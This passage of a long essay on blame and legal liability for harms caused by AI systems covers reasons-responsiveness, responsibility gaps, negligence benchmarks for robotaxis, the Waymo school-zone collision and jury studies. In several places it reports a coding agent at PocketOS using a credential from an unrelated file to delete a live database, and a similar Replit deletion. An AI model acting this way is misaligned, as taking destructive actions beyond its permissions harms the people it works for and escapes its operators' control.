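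Keshet is right about randomness, but the description of the mechanism proves less than it seems to. List would reply that a brain is also made of mindless parts, and people can still make choices. Keshet's account of training also leaves out the stage after a model learns to predict human text, when developers score the model's own answers. The point about ownership is harder to answer, because scoring can make a model less likely to delete databases without showing that it can regard an earlier deletion as its own.

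### Responding to reasons

Fleig-Goldstein proposes a test for responsiveness to reasons that doesn't require looking for beliefs inside a model. People who are committed to a rule sometimes break it, but they keep trying to follow it when that becomes harder, and they improve when they get the chance. The tester changes a system's circumstances, for example by reducing its memory or giving it misleading information, and sees whether it adjusts its methods to still do as well as it can.

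By this test, some models have improved. When a user falsely told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 was 7, it might apologise and agree, whereas GPT-4 kept answering 6. But some image generators, asked for a room with no elephant, drew an elephant, apologised when the user complained, and then drew another. Fleig-Goldstein concludes that current language models have genuine but limited commitments, and that where they can't correct an error after someone points it out, we should doubt that they are competent enough to blame.

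*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) takes a much stricter view. It argues that a system has no moral standing at all unless it can stop pursuing its objective because a norm forbids it, and that systems built to maximise a score can never do this. Such a sharp line is hard to apply even to humans. Fleig-Goldstein compares a vegan who eats meat when a restaurant offers nothing else with one who would starve first. The first is less committed, but few people would say she has no commitment.

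On the other hand, Fleig-Goldstein's test makes it very easy to qualify as having a weak commitment. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that even a stream that finds a new way downhill around a rock might qualify. Adapting to obstacles is therefore poor evidence that a system grasps a reason, unless the obstacle is itself an argument or a piece of information.

### Understanding wrong, and being open to sanction

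A model may give good answers to moral questions without understanding why they are good. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against inferring moral understanding or concern from such answers. It adds that a model can argue from several incompatible moral positions instead of holding a stable one. This is a good reason to doubt that models understand morality, though human debaters can also argue for any side.

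A less demanding kind of blame may not need that understanding. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) imagine two people who step on your foot, Abegail because someone pushed her and Babila because she wants to hurt you. Only Babila's act reveals something bad about her. The paper also describes Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit and runs over a man lying in a dark lane because stopping would delay him. It argues that the behaviour of some AI systems can similarly show a lack of good will, which makes them blameworthy in one ordinary sense. This kind of blame consists of disapproval and a bad opinion of the agent, without resentment. It can still be useful as a protest or a way to start a conversation about what the system did.

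This account applies better to an agent that ignores its limits than to one that makes a mistake. PocketOS's agent arguably showed a lack of concern for what it had permission to do when it used a token from an unrelated file. Its false belief that the volume belonged to the test copy doesn't show that lack of concern. Altehenger and colleagues also accept that an agent can be blameworthy in their sense without deserving punishment.

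According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that the responsible person is the one whose motives punishment or reward can usefully influence. A model has no salary or liberty to lose. Retraining changes how it behaves, but that is closer to repairing it than to giving it a motive. A fine does give the company that built the model a motive, so on Schlick's view we should usually look to the company for responsibility.

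Current systems therefore do fairly well on control, unevenly on responding to reasons, and poorly on being open to sanction, and their moral understanding remains in doubt. This is not enough to treat them as fully responsible agents, but it may justify the kind of disapproval that Altehenger and colleagues describe.

### Skill and responsibility

If a nine-year-old chess prodigy breaks a neighbour's window, her skill at chess is no reason to blame her as one would an adult. The abilities of AI systems can be far more uneven than a child's. Models have improved quickly on METR's software tasks, but those tasks don't measure whether a model understands wrongdoing.

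Some of the skills that make a system more capable are also needed for responsibility. To reject a user's claim that 3 + 3 was 7, GPT-4 needed better arithmetic or better judgement about when to defer to a user. A system that can't follow an explanation can't respond to the reasons in it. More capable models may therefore come closer to being responsible agents, but showing this would require evidence about those particular capacities rather than scores on coding tests.

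Fleig-Goldstein reaches a similar conclusion about self-driving cars. Even if they had fewer fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, we would still have to decide how to regard the limits that cause their remaining failures. Fleig-Goldstein's example is a driver who misses a speed-limit sign. If a dangerous overtaking car took all her attention, her limited attention excuses her. If she was upset about work, she deserves a fine but can keep her licence. If she is repeatedly drunk, she has shown that she isn't competent to drive. Fleig-Goldstein suggests sorting such limits mainly by whether the agent could reasonably improve.

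A capable system that repeats an error after every correction looks more suspicious than one that errs once, but it may be less blameworthy because it can't learn from the correction. The argument for presuming fault overlooks this. The sensible response is to supervise the system more closely or stop using it for that job.

### The responsibility gap

If AI systems are exempt, there may be harms for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains his argument, manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products, but an autonomous machine can act in ways its manufacturer could not foresee. If the manufacturer isn't responsible and the machine can't be, society must either ban such machines or accept the gap.

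Robert Sparrow made a related argument in 2007 about weapons that select their own targets. Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers didn't intend this, the commander couldn't have predicted it, and it seems pointless to punish the weapon.

Critics have attacked different steps of the argument. Altehenger and colleagues deny that the machine is always exempt, but they admit that this fills the gap only if the missing responsibility is the undemanding kind they describe. *Agency and Architectural Limits* accepts the exemption but considers the gap illusory, since designers remain responsible for how a system works, deployers for where they use it and operators for checking it. Other philosophers look for another kind of responsibility. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), Daniel Tigard emphasises responsibility for putting things right in future,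 while Trystan Goetze argues that people can take vicarious responsibility for a machine's acts because they are morally entangled with it.

Matthias concludes too quickly that nobody is responsible for an unpredictable act. A zookeeper can't predict which day a tiger will attack, but she knows enough to lock the cage. Companies can likewise know that AI agents sometimes delete the wrong thing without knowing which agent will do it next. A responsibility gap remains when nobody could have foreseen even the general kind of harm. Another may remain when people want someone punished but can't find a suitable person.

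The gap is also harder to close if nobody can find the person behind an agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that ways of holding the AI itself accountable would be useful in such cases. This is a practical reason to treat a system *as if* it were responsible, and it would apply even if the system understood nothing.

### Ayres and Balkin's risky agents

Lawyers can avoid much of this dispute by judging what an AI system does without deciding whether it is to blame. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from the problem that many laws depend on what a person intended or knew. If AI programs have no intentions, a company might escape liability by having a program do what its employees used to do.

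One proposed remedy is for courts to ascribe intentions to a program, presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Another is to apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care, which doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. In both cases, people and companies bear the consequences. They may be liable for what a program does on their behalf, for training or supervising it badly, or for offering others a program that creates foreseeable risks.

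Ayres and Balkin also explain why human defendants sometimes get a more lenient test. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, because a stricter rule might frighten people out of saying true and useful things. This reason doesn't apply to a language model, which has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

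Suppose a user asks a model to list a man's crimes, and it invents several. Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a defectively designed product. They would ask whether its designers took reasonable care over training data, filters and testing, not whether the model was as careful as a good journalist. A user who publishes the list must also take reasonable care, which for now means checking it. Ayres and Balkin allow that users may one day be able to rely on models that seldom invent things, so greater capability could give a user a better excuse for not checking.

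The proposal is less clear about whose conduct the court should measure. Ayres and Balkin say that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one, which suggests comparing the program's conduct with a person's. In the defamation example they judge the designers instead. These approaches can give different answers, because even careful designers may produce a model that occasionally does something no careful person would do. (The choice of a standard for the system's own conduct is a further problem.)

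In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) go further in treating AI conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which agents persist with a goal and develop strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should count an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. Like Ayres and Balkin, they don't think this requires making the agent a legal person.

English law gives AI no legal personality. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026, covers harms that nobody caused deliberately. It treats AI as a tool that cannot itself be liable, according to *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026). A barrister who files a document containing cases that an AI system invented has breached a duty of care. The statement is guidance and doesn't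 bind judges (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

Legal personality doesn't settle whether an AI system can be morally at fault. A newborn baby and a company are both legal persons, but the baby is exempt from blame and the company feels no remorse. Parliament could let people sue AI systems without making the systems any more morally responsible.

### Whom people blame

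People often blame machines anyway. This can show what juries are likely to do, but it doesn't show that the machines are at fault, since people also get angry at printers, which can't be at fault.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked the participants to divide the fault again without the AI.

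Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the researchers' checks in both stories, 36 percent gave the AI some fault at least once. In a story about lost business data, one gave it 65 percent because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". When the AI was no longer an option, its share often went to someone other than the company. Three participants who had divided the fault identically in a story about a leaked manuscript then made these changes:

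| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved the AI's whole share to the company. The second scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The third blamed the victim much more than before, although the victim's conduct was the same. If the loss were $100,000 and a court reduced the damages by the victim's share of fault, that increase would cost the victim $15,000.

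In 73 percent of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the fault moved to the victim, the user or both. Most of this shift only scaled up the other parties' shares in proportion, but in 27 percent of the answers the researchers could compare, it went further. These results suggest that judges should tell jurors where the AI's share belongs, even if exempting AI systems is right in principle.

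Participants who thought the AI systems they use every day were better at planning and self-control assigned only slightly more fault to the AI in the stories. The correlation was 0.12, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.25, so there may be no relationship. This is also a weak test of whether perceived ability affects blame, because participants did not rate the systems in the stories.

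The evidence is stronger for people and companies. Participants said whether each had a duty to prevent the harm and whether each had the capacity to. Among 381 pairs in which both parties had caused the harm unintentionally, the party with more of these two features received at least as much fault 84 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent if the shares of fault were shuffled at random. This fits the idea that people blame a company more if it could have prevented the harm, although the ranking combines capacity with duty and doesn't separate their effects.

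Working with an AI can also increase blame for a human. In the first study reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person with an AI teammate more responsible for a bad moral outcome than a person with a human teammate.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments in Britain and the United States about someone hacking bank accounts. In the first, 50 participants read that a user told an AI to make money and that it chose to hack the accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. Two later experiments, each with about 160 participants, varied the instruction and reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the order and a human did the hacking. The average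 blame for whoever did the hacking was:

| Who did the hacking | Ordered to hack | Told only to make money |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 47 | 74 |
| Human | 87 | 94 |

These figures don't fit well with the popular idea that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. The bank customers lost their money in every version, but participants blamed the AI much more when it had chosen to hack than when it was following an order. The choice made less difference to how much they blamed the human. The comparison is rough, because blame ratings for human hackers were already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise, and because the stories varied freedom of action rather than intention alone. Results from other situations also conflict. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both had made an error, and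 another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story, participants blamed the user less but the AI about as much as before. They judged the developer about as harshly for never running safety tests as for ignoring a warning from them. When the developer had ignored the warning, they also thought it was better able to foresee the harm than the user who had ordered the hacking. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people assume developers know more about their systems. If so, blame depends more on what people think the developer knows than on how capable the AI is.

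None of these experiments varied the AI's skill while keeping everything else the same. In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, only 6 percent of participants' explanations mentioned the AI's capabilities, while 20 percent mentioned its autonomy. To test the effect of skill directly, researchers could give all participants the same account of an agent deleting a database, but tell half of them that the agent almost never fails at such jobs and the other half that it often does.

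## Against whom should an AI system's conduct be measured?

Courts and regulators can ask whether an AI system acted carefully even if nobody can blame it for carelessness. To answer, they have to compare what it did with what someone or something else would have done, and the choice of comparison can decide the case. Suppose a robotaxi hits a child after braking faster than any person could have. It did better than a human driver would have in the same spot, but worse than a rival robotaxi that would have stopped in time or a local parent who would have been driving more slowly.

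The four main candidates for comparison are a reasonable person, a human expert, other AI systems, and everyone who does the same work, whether human or machine.

### A reasonable person or an expert

The simplest proposal is to judge AI systems as courts already judge people. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, notes that AI systems increasingly work in areas where human behaviour has set the norm. American law often judges that behaviour by the reasonable person standard, and Rane argues that this standard gives useful guidelines for AI too. It also lets pedestrians expect the same care from every vehicle, whether a person or an AI is driving.

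An untrained person can't read a chest scan or manage a cloud database, so an AI system doing such work has to be measured against a competent member of the profession. Most of PocketOS's customers would not have known that a storage volume has an identifier, but a competent database engineer would have known and would have checked it before deleting anything. By this benchmark, the coding agent's conduct was poor. The right benchmark is less obvious when a general-purpose chatbot answers a question about a rash. A doctor would ask more questions, while a well-read friend would just give an opinion. The fairer comparison probably depends on what the company led its users to expect.

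Machines also have abilities that no driver or doctor has. The superior-knowledge rule suggests treating these abilities as part of the circumstances. A court would then ask what a reasonable driver would do if she could see in the dark and react almost instantly. But jurors have never met such a driver, and their own experience helps them less the more the machine's abilities differ from theirs.

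The standard of a reasonable person can be much stricter than that of an average one. Suppose that drunk, exhausted or distracted people drive 10 percent of all miles and cause 22 injuries per million miles, while everyone else causes 2. The average is then 4 injuries per million miles. A self-driving system that causes 3.2 is safer than the average driver, but it causes 60 percent more injuries per mile than sober, rested and attentive drivers do. A company that advertises its product as "safer than human drivers" could mean either comparison.

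### Abbott's reasonable computer

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) proposes that courts should eventually compare machines with other machines. He starts from a mismatch in American law. If a crane operator misjudges where to put a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by, the victim must show that the operator was negligent. If a computer operating the crane makes the same misjudgement, the supplier is probably strictly liable, because the law treats the crane as a defective product. Abbott thinks this discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines.

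He illustrates the drawback with arithmetic. Suppose a human driver causes one death every 100 million miles and a computer causes one every billion. If each drives ten billion miles, together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total only to 101, whereas replacing the human with a second computer of the original kind reduces it to 20.

Abbott would therefore relax the rule for suppliers who can prove that their computer is safer on average than a person. They would be liable only if the computer's act was negligent, and the court would judge what the computer did, not how well anyone had designed it. Strict liability would return if later evidence contradicted that proof, for example if a company had predicted one death every 200 million miles but its cars were causing one every 50 million.

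At this stage, Abbott's scheme goes in the opposite direction from the argument for presuming fault. A supplier pays for every accident its system causes until the system is proven, and after that only for those caused by negligence.

Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would make the standard stricter by using them as the benchmark for everyone, including human drivers. He imagines a child running into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph. If an automated car of the same model would have stopped in about 100 feet, a human driver who hits the child would be liable, even if no human could have stopped in time. Abbott makes exceptions for people who could not get or afford an automated car, or who had an overriding reason not to use one.

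On this view, people lose an excuse as AI improves. A driver whose abilities have not changed can no longer defend herself by saying that she did as well as anyone could. Abbott accepts this result because the law already refuses that defence to people who are slower or clumsier than average, and everyone is slow and clumsy compared with a good enough computer. As with learner drivers, the result is easier to accept as a rule about who pays than as a judgement about blame.

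A less radical rule would keep the reasonable person as the standard but assume that she lets the computer drive. Abbott rejects this rule because of cases like black ice. Suppose self-driving cars are ten times safer than human drivers overall but only half as safe on ice. A woman driving her own car skids on a frozen patch where the computer would have skidded too. Under this rule she might be liable just for driving, although she was the better driver in those conditions.

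Computers would also have to meet the computer standard. If a self-driving Audi hit a child, the court could consider how quickly self-driving Volvos stop. Abbott leaves open whether the standard should be the industry's customary technology, the average or the safest, but the choice could decide a case. Suppose most self-driving cars need 110 feet to stop, the best model needs 80, and a child runs out 100 feet ahead. A typical car would hit the child, and it would be negligent under the safest standard but not under the customary one. Courts that adopted the safest standard would find nearly every manufacturer negligent until it matched the best model.

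The customary standard can be too lenient, because a whole industry can share a fault. If every coding agent tended to delete storage volumes without checking them, the deletion at PocketOS would look normal under this standard. Judges would need to be able to reject such a custom, as English judges already can in medical cases.

### Diamantis's combined rate

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, objects to judging AI against either humans or machines alone. He argues that the reasonable-person standard is too low, because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks, and that many fields have too few algorithms to compare AI only with other AI. Under his proposed hybrid standard, an algorithm is negligent if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI, who do the same thing.

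Suppose humans cause 4 injuries per million miles and existing AI systems cause 2. If AI drives a share *s* of all miles, the combined rate is:

4 × (1 − s) + 2 × s = 4 − 2s

A company now introduces a system that causes 3.2 injuries per million miles. The table leaves out the new system's miles, which at first are too few to affect the total.

| Share of miles driven by AI | Combined injuries per million miles | New system, at 3.2 |
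|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | Passes |
| 40% | 3.2 | Level |
| 50% | 3.0 | Fails |
| 90% | 2.2 | Fails |

The new system becomes negligent when AI's share rises above 40 percent, even though the system itself has not changed. Diamantis sees this as an advantage, because the standard becomes stricter for AI as algorithms improve and spread.

How fair it is to judge an older AI system by current standards depends partly on whether its developer can still change or withdraw it. A company that runs its own robotaxis decides every day whether to keep them on the road, and can usually update their software. It has little reason to object, just as a surgeon can't defend an operation today by showing that the technique was acceptable thirty years ago. A company that sold its cars outright and can no longer change them has more reason to object.

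But the surgeon's standard rises because doctors learn something, while the combined rate can fall without any new knowledge. In the example, systems that cause only 2 injuries per million miles already existed when AI drove 10 percent of miles. The developer could have matched them then as easily as later, yet it met the standard then and fails it at 50 percent because its competitors have become popular. Diamantis could reply that wide use shows a safer technology to be practical and affordable, which is also a condition of Abbott's computer standard. But market share is a rough measure of practicality and affordability, since a safe system may spread slowly for reasons unrelated to cost, such as a shortage of licences.

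Diamantis also says that the standard encourages firms to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and only those. That is true if a new system replaces human and AI driving in proportion to their shares of total miles, but it may not. When AI drives half of all miles, the new system prevents 0.8 injuries for every million miles it takes over from human drivers. It is still negligent under the standard, which discourages a release that would make the roads safer. When AI drives 10 percent of miles, the system is not negligent under the standard, even though it adds 1.2 injuries for every million miles it takes over from existing AI systems.

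In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis confirmed that a company would owe nothing for a fatal malfunction if its cars caused fewer accidents than the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 3.8 injuries per million miles and each injury costs $100,000. A company whose cars cause 3.9 injuries per million miles pays $390,000 per million miles, and one whose cars cause 3.7 pays nothing. Companies just above the baseline would have a strong reason to improve, or to choose easier roads and report fewer injuries. Companies below it would have less reason to do any of this, apart from the expectation that the baseline will keep falling.

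The standard may also stop moving if one system becomes dominant. If the new system drives 80 percent of all miles and humans drive the rest, the combined rate is 3.36, so the system passes again, mostly because the court is comparing it with itself.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

The British Parliament has chosen a human benchmark for self-driving vehicles. Under section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must draw up principles for assessing whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be.

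Parliament asked for both of these aims, but a system can meet one without meeting the other. In the example with drunk and distracted drivers, a system that causes 3.2 injuries per million miles makes the roads safer if it replaces drivers who cause 4 on average. It still fails the careful-driver test, because sober and attentive people cause only 2.

The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles*, published on 17 June 2026, sets out draft principles that would require only safety "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers. The department argues that this is already well above average driving, which includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. It adds that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would go beyond a planned United Nations regulation and delay the cars' arrival. When an earlier government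 proposed the same standard, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it. Several opponents objected because they wanted something more ambitious.

Some critics, including the newsletter Changing Lanes, find the benchmark too low. Its *Ten Times Safer* points out that human driving led to more than 40,000 deaths in 2023 and calls for a roughly tenfold improvement. But that figure is not a fair measure of the British test, because it includes deaths caused by drivers the test excludes. The stronger argument for a higher standard is that a machine that never gets tired or drunk should be able to do better than a person who is merely driving well.

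"Careful and competent" can also mean different things. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing self-driving cars with someone who drives well enough to start training as a driving examiner, which is close to the expert benchmark. The Law Commissions of England and Scotland earlier put forward three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through his own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

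The British draft describes behaviour and sets no numerical target. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to road and weather conditions, and taking particular care around children and other vulnerable people. The department rejected a target such as "*x* percent fewer collisions" because self-driving cars have driven too little in Britain to prove that they meet one, and collision figures are available only after the cars are on the road. A regulator would need records of about 300 million miles to show, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that a system causing 3.2 injuries per million miles is worse than a baseline of 3.0. The same difficulty would arise under Diamantis's test whenever a system was close to the threshold.

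Describing behaviour avoids that problem but relies on the department's assumption that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers, and that the roads will then become safer. A vehicle might behave well throughout its tests and still have a defect that shows up once in ten million miles. The Act partly guards against this by requiring ministers to monitor the vehicles' performance and report on it every year.

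The principles are not yet in force. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reported that the consultation would run until 9 September and that the final statement would go before Parliament in 2027. The minister can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses approve the statement. Industry seems content with the draft, and ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) calls it a strong and sensible foundation.

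### The collision in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody at the wheel hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to *ODI Resume* (2026), the document with which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its inquiry, parents were dropping off their children, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV towards the school, and Waymo reported minor injuries.

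Waymo defends its car's conduct by comparing it with a human driver's. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so by these figures the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy that the human driver would have.

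This is good evidence about how the car reacted, but an attentive driver is not necessarily a careful one. The model seems to put the human in the robotaxi's place, at the same speed, when the child appears. A parent who had slowed to 10 mph because of the crossing guard and the double-parked cars could not have hit the child at 14 mph, however slow her reactions.

NHTSA is examining that earlier choice by asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It will also look at how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including whether they keep to speed limits, and at what the car did after the impact.

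A rough calculation shows how much the car's approach speed may have mattered. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the *square* of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 reduces the square by 253 (289 minus 36), and the square root of 253 is about 15.9. With the same braking, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before it reached the child. Driving 200 metres at 15 mph instead of 17 takes about three and a half seconds longer, which is a tiny burden under the Hand formula, even if the car slows down outside every school on every school day.

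The calculation relies on hindsight, because any particular collision could have been avoided at some lower speed. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* objects to judging machines this way. If people decide what was reasonable only after a crash, every crash can become evidence that the system should have been more careful, and no system could ever meet the standard. It calls for guidance that shapes a machine's behaviour in advance. That demand is fair, and easier to meet for a robotaxi than for a person, since a company can set a maximum speed for streets with double-parked cars near a school. But NHTSA's question is still fair, because drivers knew long before this collision that children run out from behind parked cars, and there was plenty of warning on this street.

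The benchmarks give different verdicts on the same few seconds.

| Benchmark | What it compares | Result for the Waymo car |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable person, once the child appears | Reactions and braking | Better than the modelled human |
| Reasonable person, on the approach | Speed and caution near the school | Undecided |
| Human expert | What a driving examiner, for example, would have done | Undecided, but stricter on the approach |
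| Abbott's reasonable computer | How other self-driving cars would have handled the scene | Unknown without a reconstruction |
| Diamantis's combined rate | Waymo's injuries per mile against everyone's | Probably passes |

The last result comes from Waymo's overall record. *Automated vehicles* cites the company's own peer-reviewed research, which found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo also claims 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Robotaxis still drive only a small share of American miles, so Diamantis's baseline would be close to the human rate, and Waymo's rate would be well below it. Waymo would then owe the child nothing, even if its car had approached the school much too fast.

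Comparison with typical drivers also favours Waymo on speed. Billy Riggs, who studies self-driving cars at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. But speeding past schools isn't reasonable just because many people do it, and a careful driver sometimes goes well below the limit.

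In early December 2026 the inquiry appeared to be still open, at the stage NHTSA calls a preliminary evaluation, with no published finding. (In November NHTSA opened a separate recall query over Waymo's cars and school buses, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports.)

### When the record and the event disagree

Diamantis judges a system by its rate of injuries, while NHTSA's question about caution concerns one event. Conduct can pass either test and fail the other. A system with an excellent record may drive through a red light in clear weather and kill someone. A system with a poor record may hit a man who falls from a footbridge directly in front of it, when no human or machine could have stopped in time. On Diamantis's test, the company behind the first system owes nothing and the company behind the second has to pay.

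No court would treat human drivers like this. Someone who runs a red light can't escape liability by pointing to thirty years without an accident, and a driver with a terrible record isn't liable for a collision she did nothing to cause.

One reason to give a machine's record more weight, though, is that thousands of robotaxis running the same software are in effect one driver with a very long history. Their injury rate is much better evidence of how well the company built and tested them than any single collision. The rate is therefore more useful for deciding whether a system should be on the road, but it is of little use for deciding whether a particular victim has a claim, because it leaves out how she was hurt.

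Averages can also hide a danger to one group. Suppose human drivers cause 3.8 injuries to adults and 0.2 to children per million miles, while a new system causes 2.4 to adults and 0.8 to children. Its total is 3.2, so it passes Diamantis's test when AI drives 10 percent of miles, but it injures children four times as often as people do. Abbott would accept something similar at the stage where a supplier proves that its system is safer overall. He imagines cars that are unusually likely to hit white vehicles, and he would accept this if the cars have fewer collisions in total and their collisions with white vehicles are not disproportionately harmful. A court would still compare the car's act in each collision with a reasonable person's, so the supplier would probably have to pay for any collision that a reasonable person would have avoided.

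Besides a large overall improvement, *Ten Times Safer* requires that the system be no worse than human drivers in any set of conditions it was designed for. The draft British principles similarly rule out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Either rule would exclude the system that is dangerous to children, provided someone collects separate figures for them.

The choice between rates and events also affects whether greater capability weakens an excuse. If Waymo halved its injury rate, it would pass Diamantis's test more easily and have a complete defense to a claim over its next collision. But an investigator examining how the car approached the school would expect more of it if it had become better at predicting where children might run out, because it would have had better reason to slow down.

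## Can developers plead that they did not know or could not prevent the harm?

A developer may not be at fault even if its AI system did worse than a careful person would have, because a company can take every reasonable precaution and still release a product that hurts someone. An accused developer may answer that the system acted on its own, that nobody could have foreseen the failure, that the rest of the industry does the same, or that errors are inevitable and users knew it. Asbestos makers and tugboat owners made similar arguments long before AI. Judges have often given more weight to what the company could have found out than to what it knew.

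### "The system acted on its own"

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars. The case appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill to abolish this defence.

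Legislators abolished the defence even though the committee knew of no defendant who had won with it. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records final votes of 38 to 0 in the Senate and 78 to 0 in the Assembly. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from pleading that it caused the harm autonomously. If one of PocketOS's customers sued in California over its lost bookings, the rule would bind both PocketOS and Anthropic.

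The rule is narrow. Technet, a trade association, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that an early version of the bill might stop companies from presenting any evidence about an AI system. Legislators amended it in September 2025, and the final text lets defendants argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. Claimants still have to prove every part of their case, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, accepted that it would not make this any easier.

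The statute therefore removes an excuse without creating a presumption, and developers can still raise much of that excuse as an argument about foreseeability. Anthropic could not plead that Claude chose to delete PocketOS's database. It could still argue that nobody would have predicted the exact sequence that led from a credential mismatch to the deletion, and few people would have. But by April 2026 anyone in the business could have predicted that a coding agent might delete a live database, because Replit's agent had reportedly done so nine months earlier. Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and an agent deleting a live database would probably qualify.

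English lawyers reach a similar result by comparing AI systems with children. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes this comparison, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce made in its July 2026 statement on AI harms. An adult who carelessly leaves a child with matches is usually still responsible for the fire, even though the child lit it on purpose. Similarly, a careless developer can't escape liability just because an AI system's own "decision" came between the carelessness and the harm.

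The comparison still requires someone to have been careless. Whittaker, who was in the group of experts that advised on the statement, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that an English employer is liable for an employee's wrongs even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Nobody is liable in this way for an AI system, because it is not a legal person. Suppose a warehouse clerk carelessly tells a lorry driver that a loading bay is clear, and the lorry crushes a visitor. Her employer has to pay, however well it trained her. If an AI agent gave the same all-clear, the visitor would have to show that someone had been careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent. So although a company cannot defend itself by blaming the system, it may still be better off than if a person had made the mistake.

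### "Nobody could have foreseen it"

Clarence Borel worked as an insulation installer, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. His clothes were thick with asbestos dust by the end of each day, but he and his colleagues believed that the dust dissolved when it reached their lungs. He died of diseases caused by the asbestos before his case came to trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the jury's verdict against the manufacturers.

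The judges held manufacturers to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". A manufacturer has to keep up with scientific research, and courts presume that it knows the findings. It also has to test its products as thoroughly as their dangers warrant, rather than wait for others to discover those dangers. Doctors had been reporting asbestosis, a lung disease, since the 1920s, but none of the manufacturers had tested how their products affected the workers who used them.

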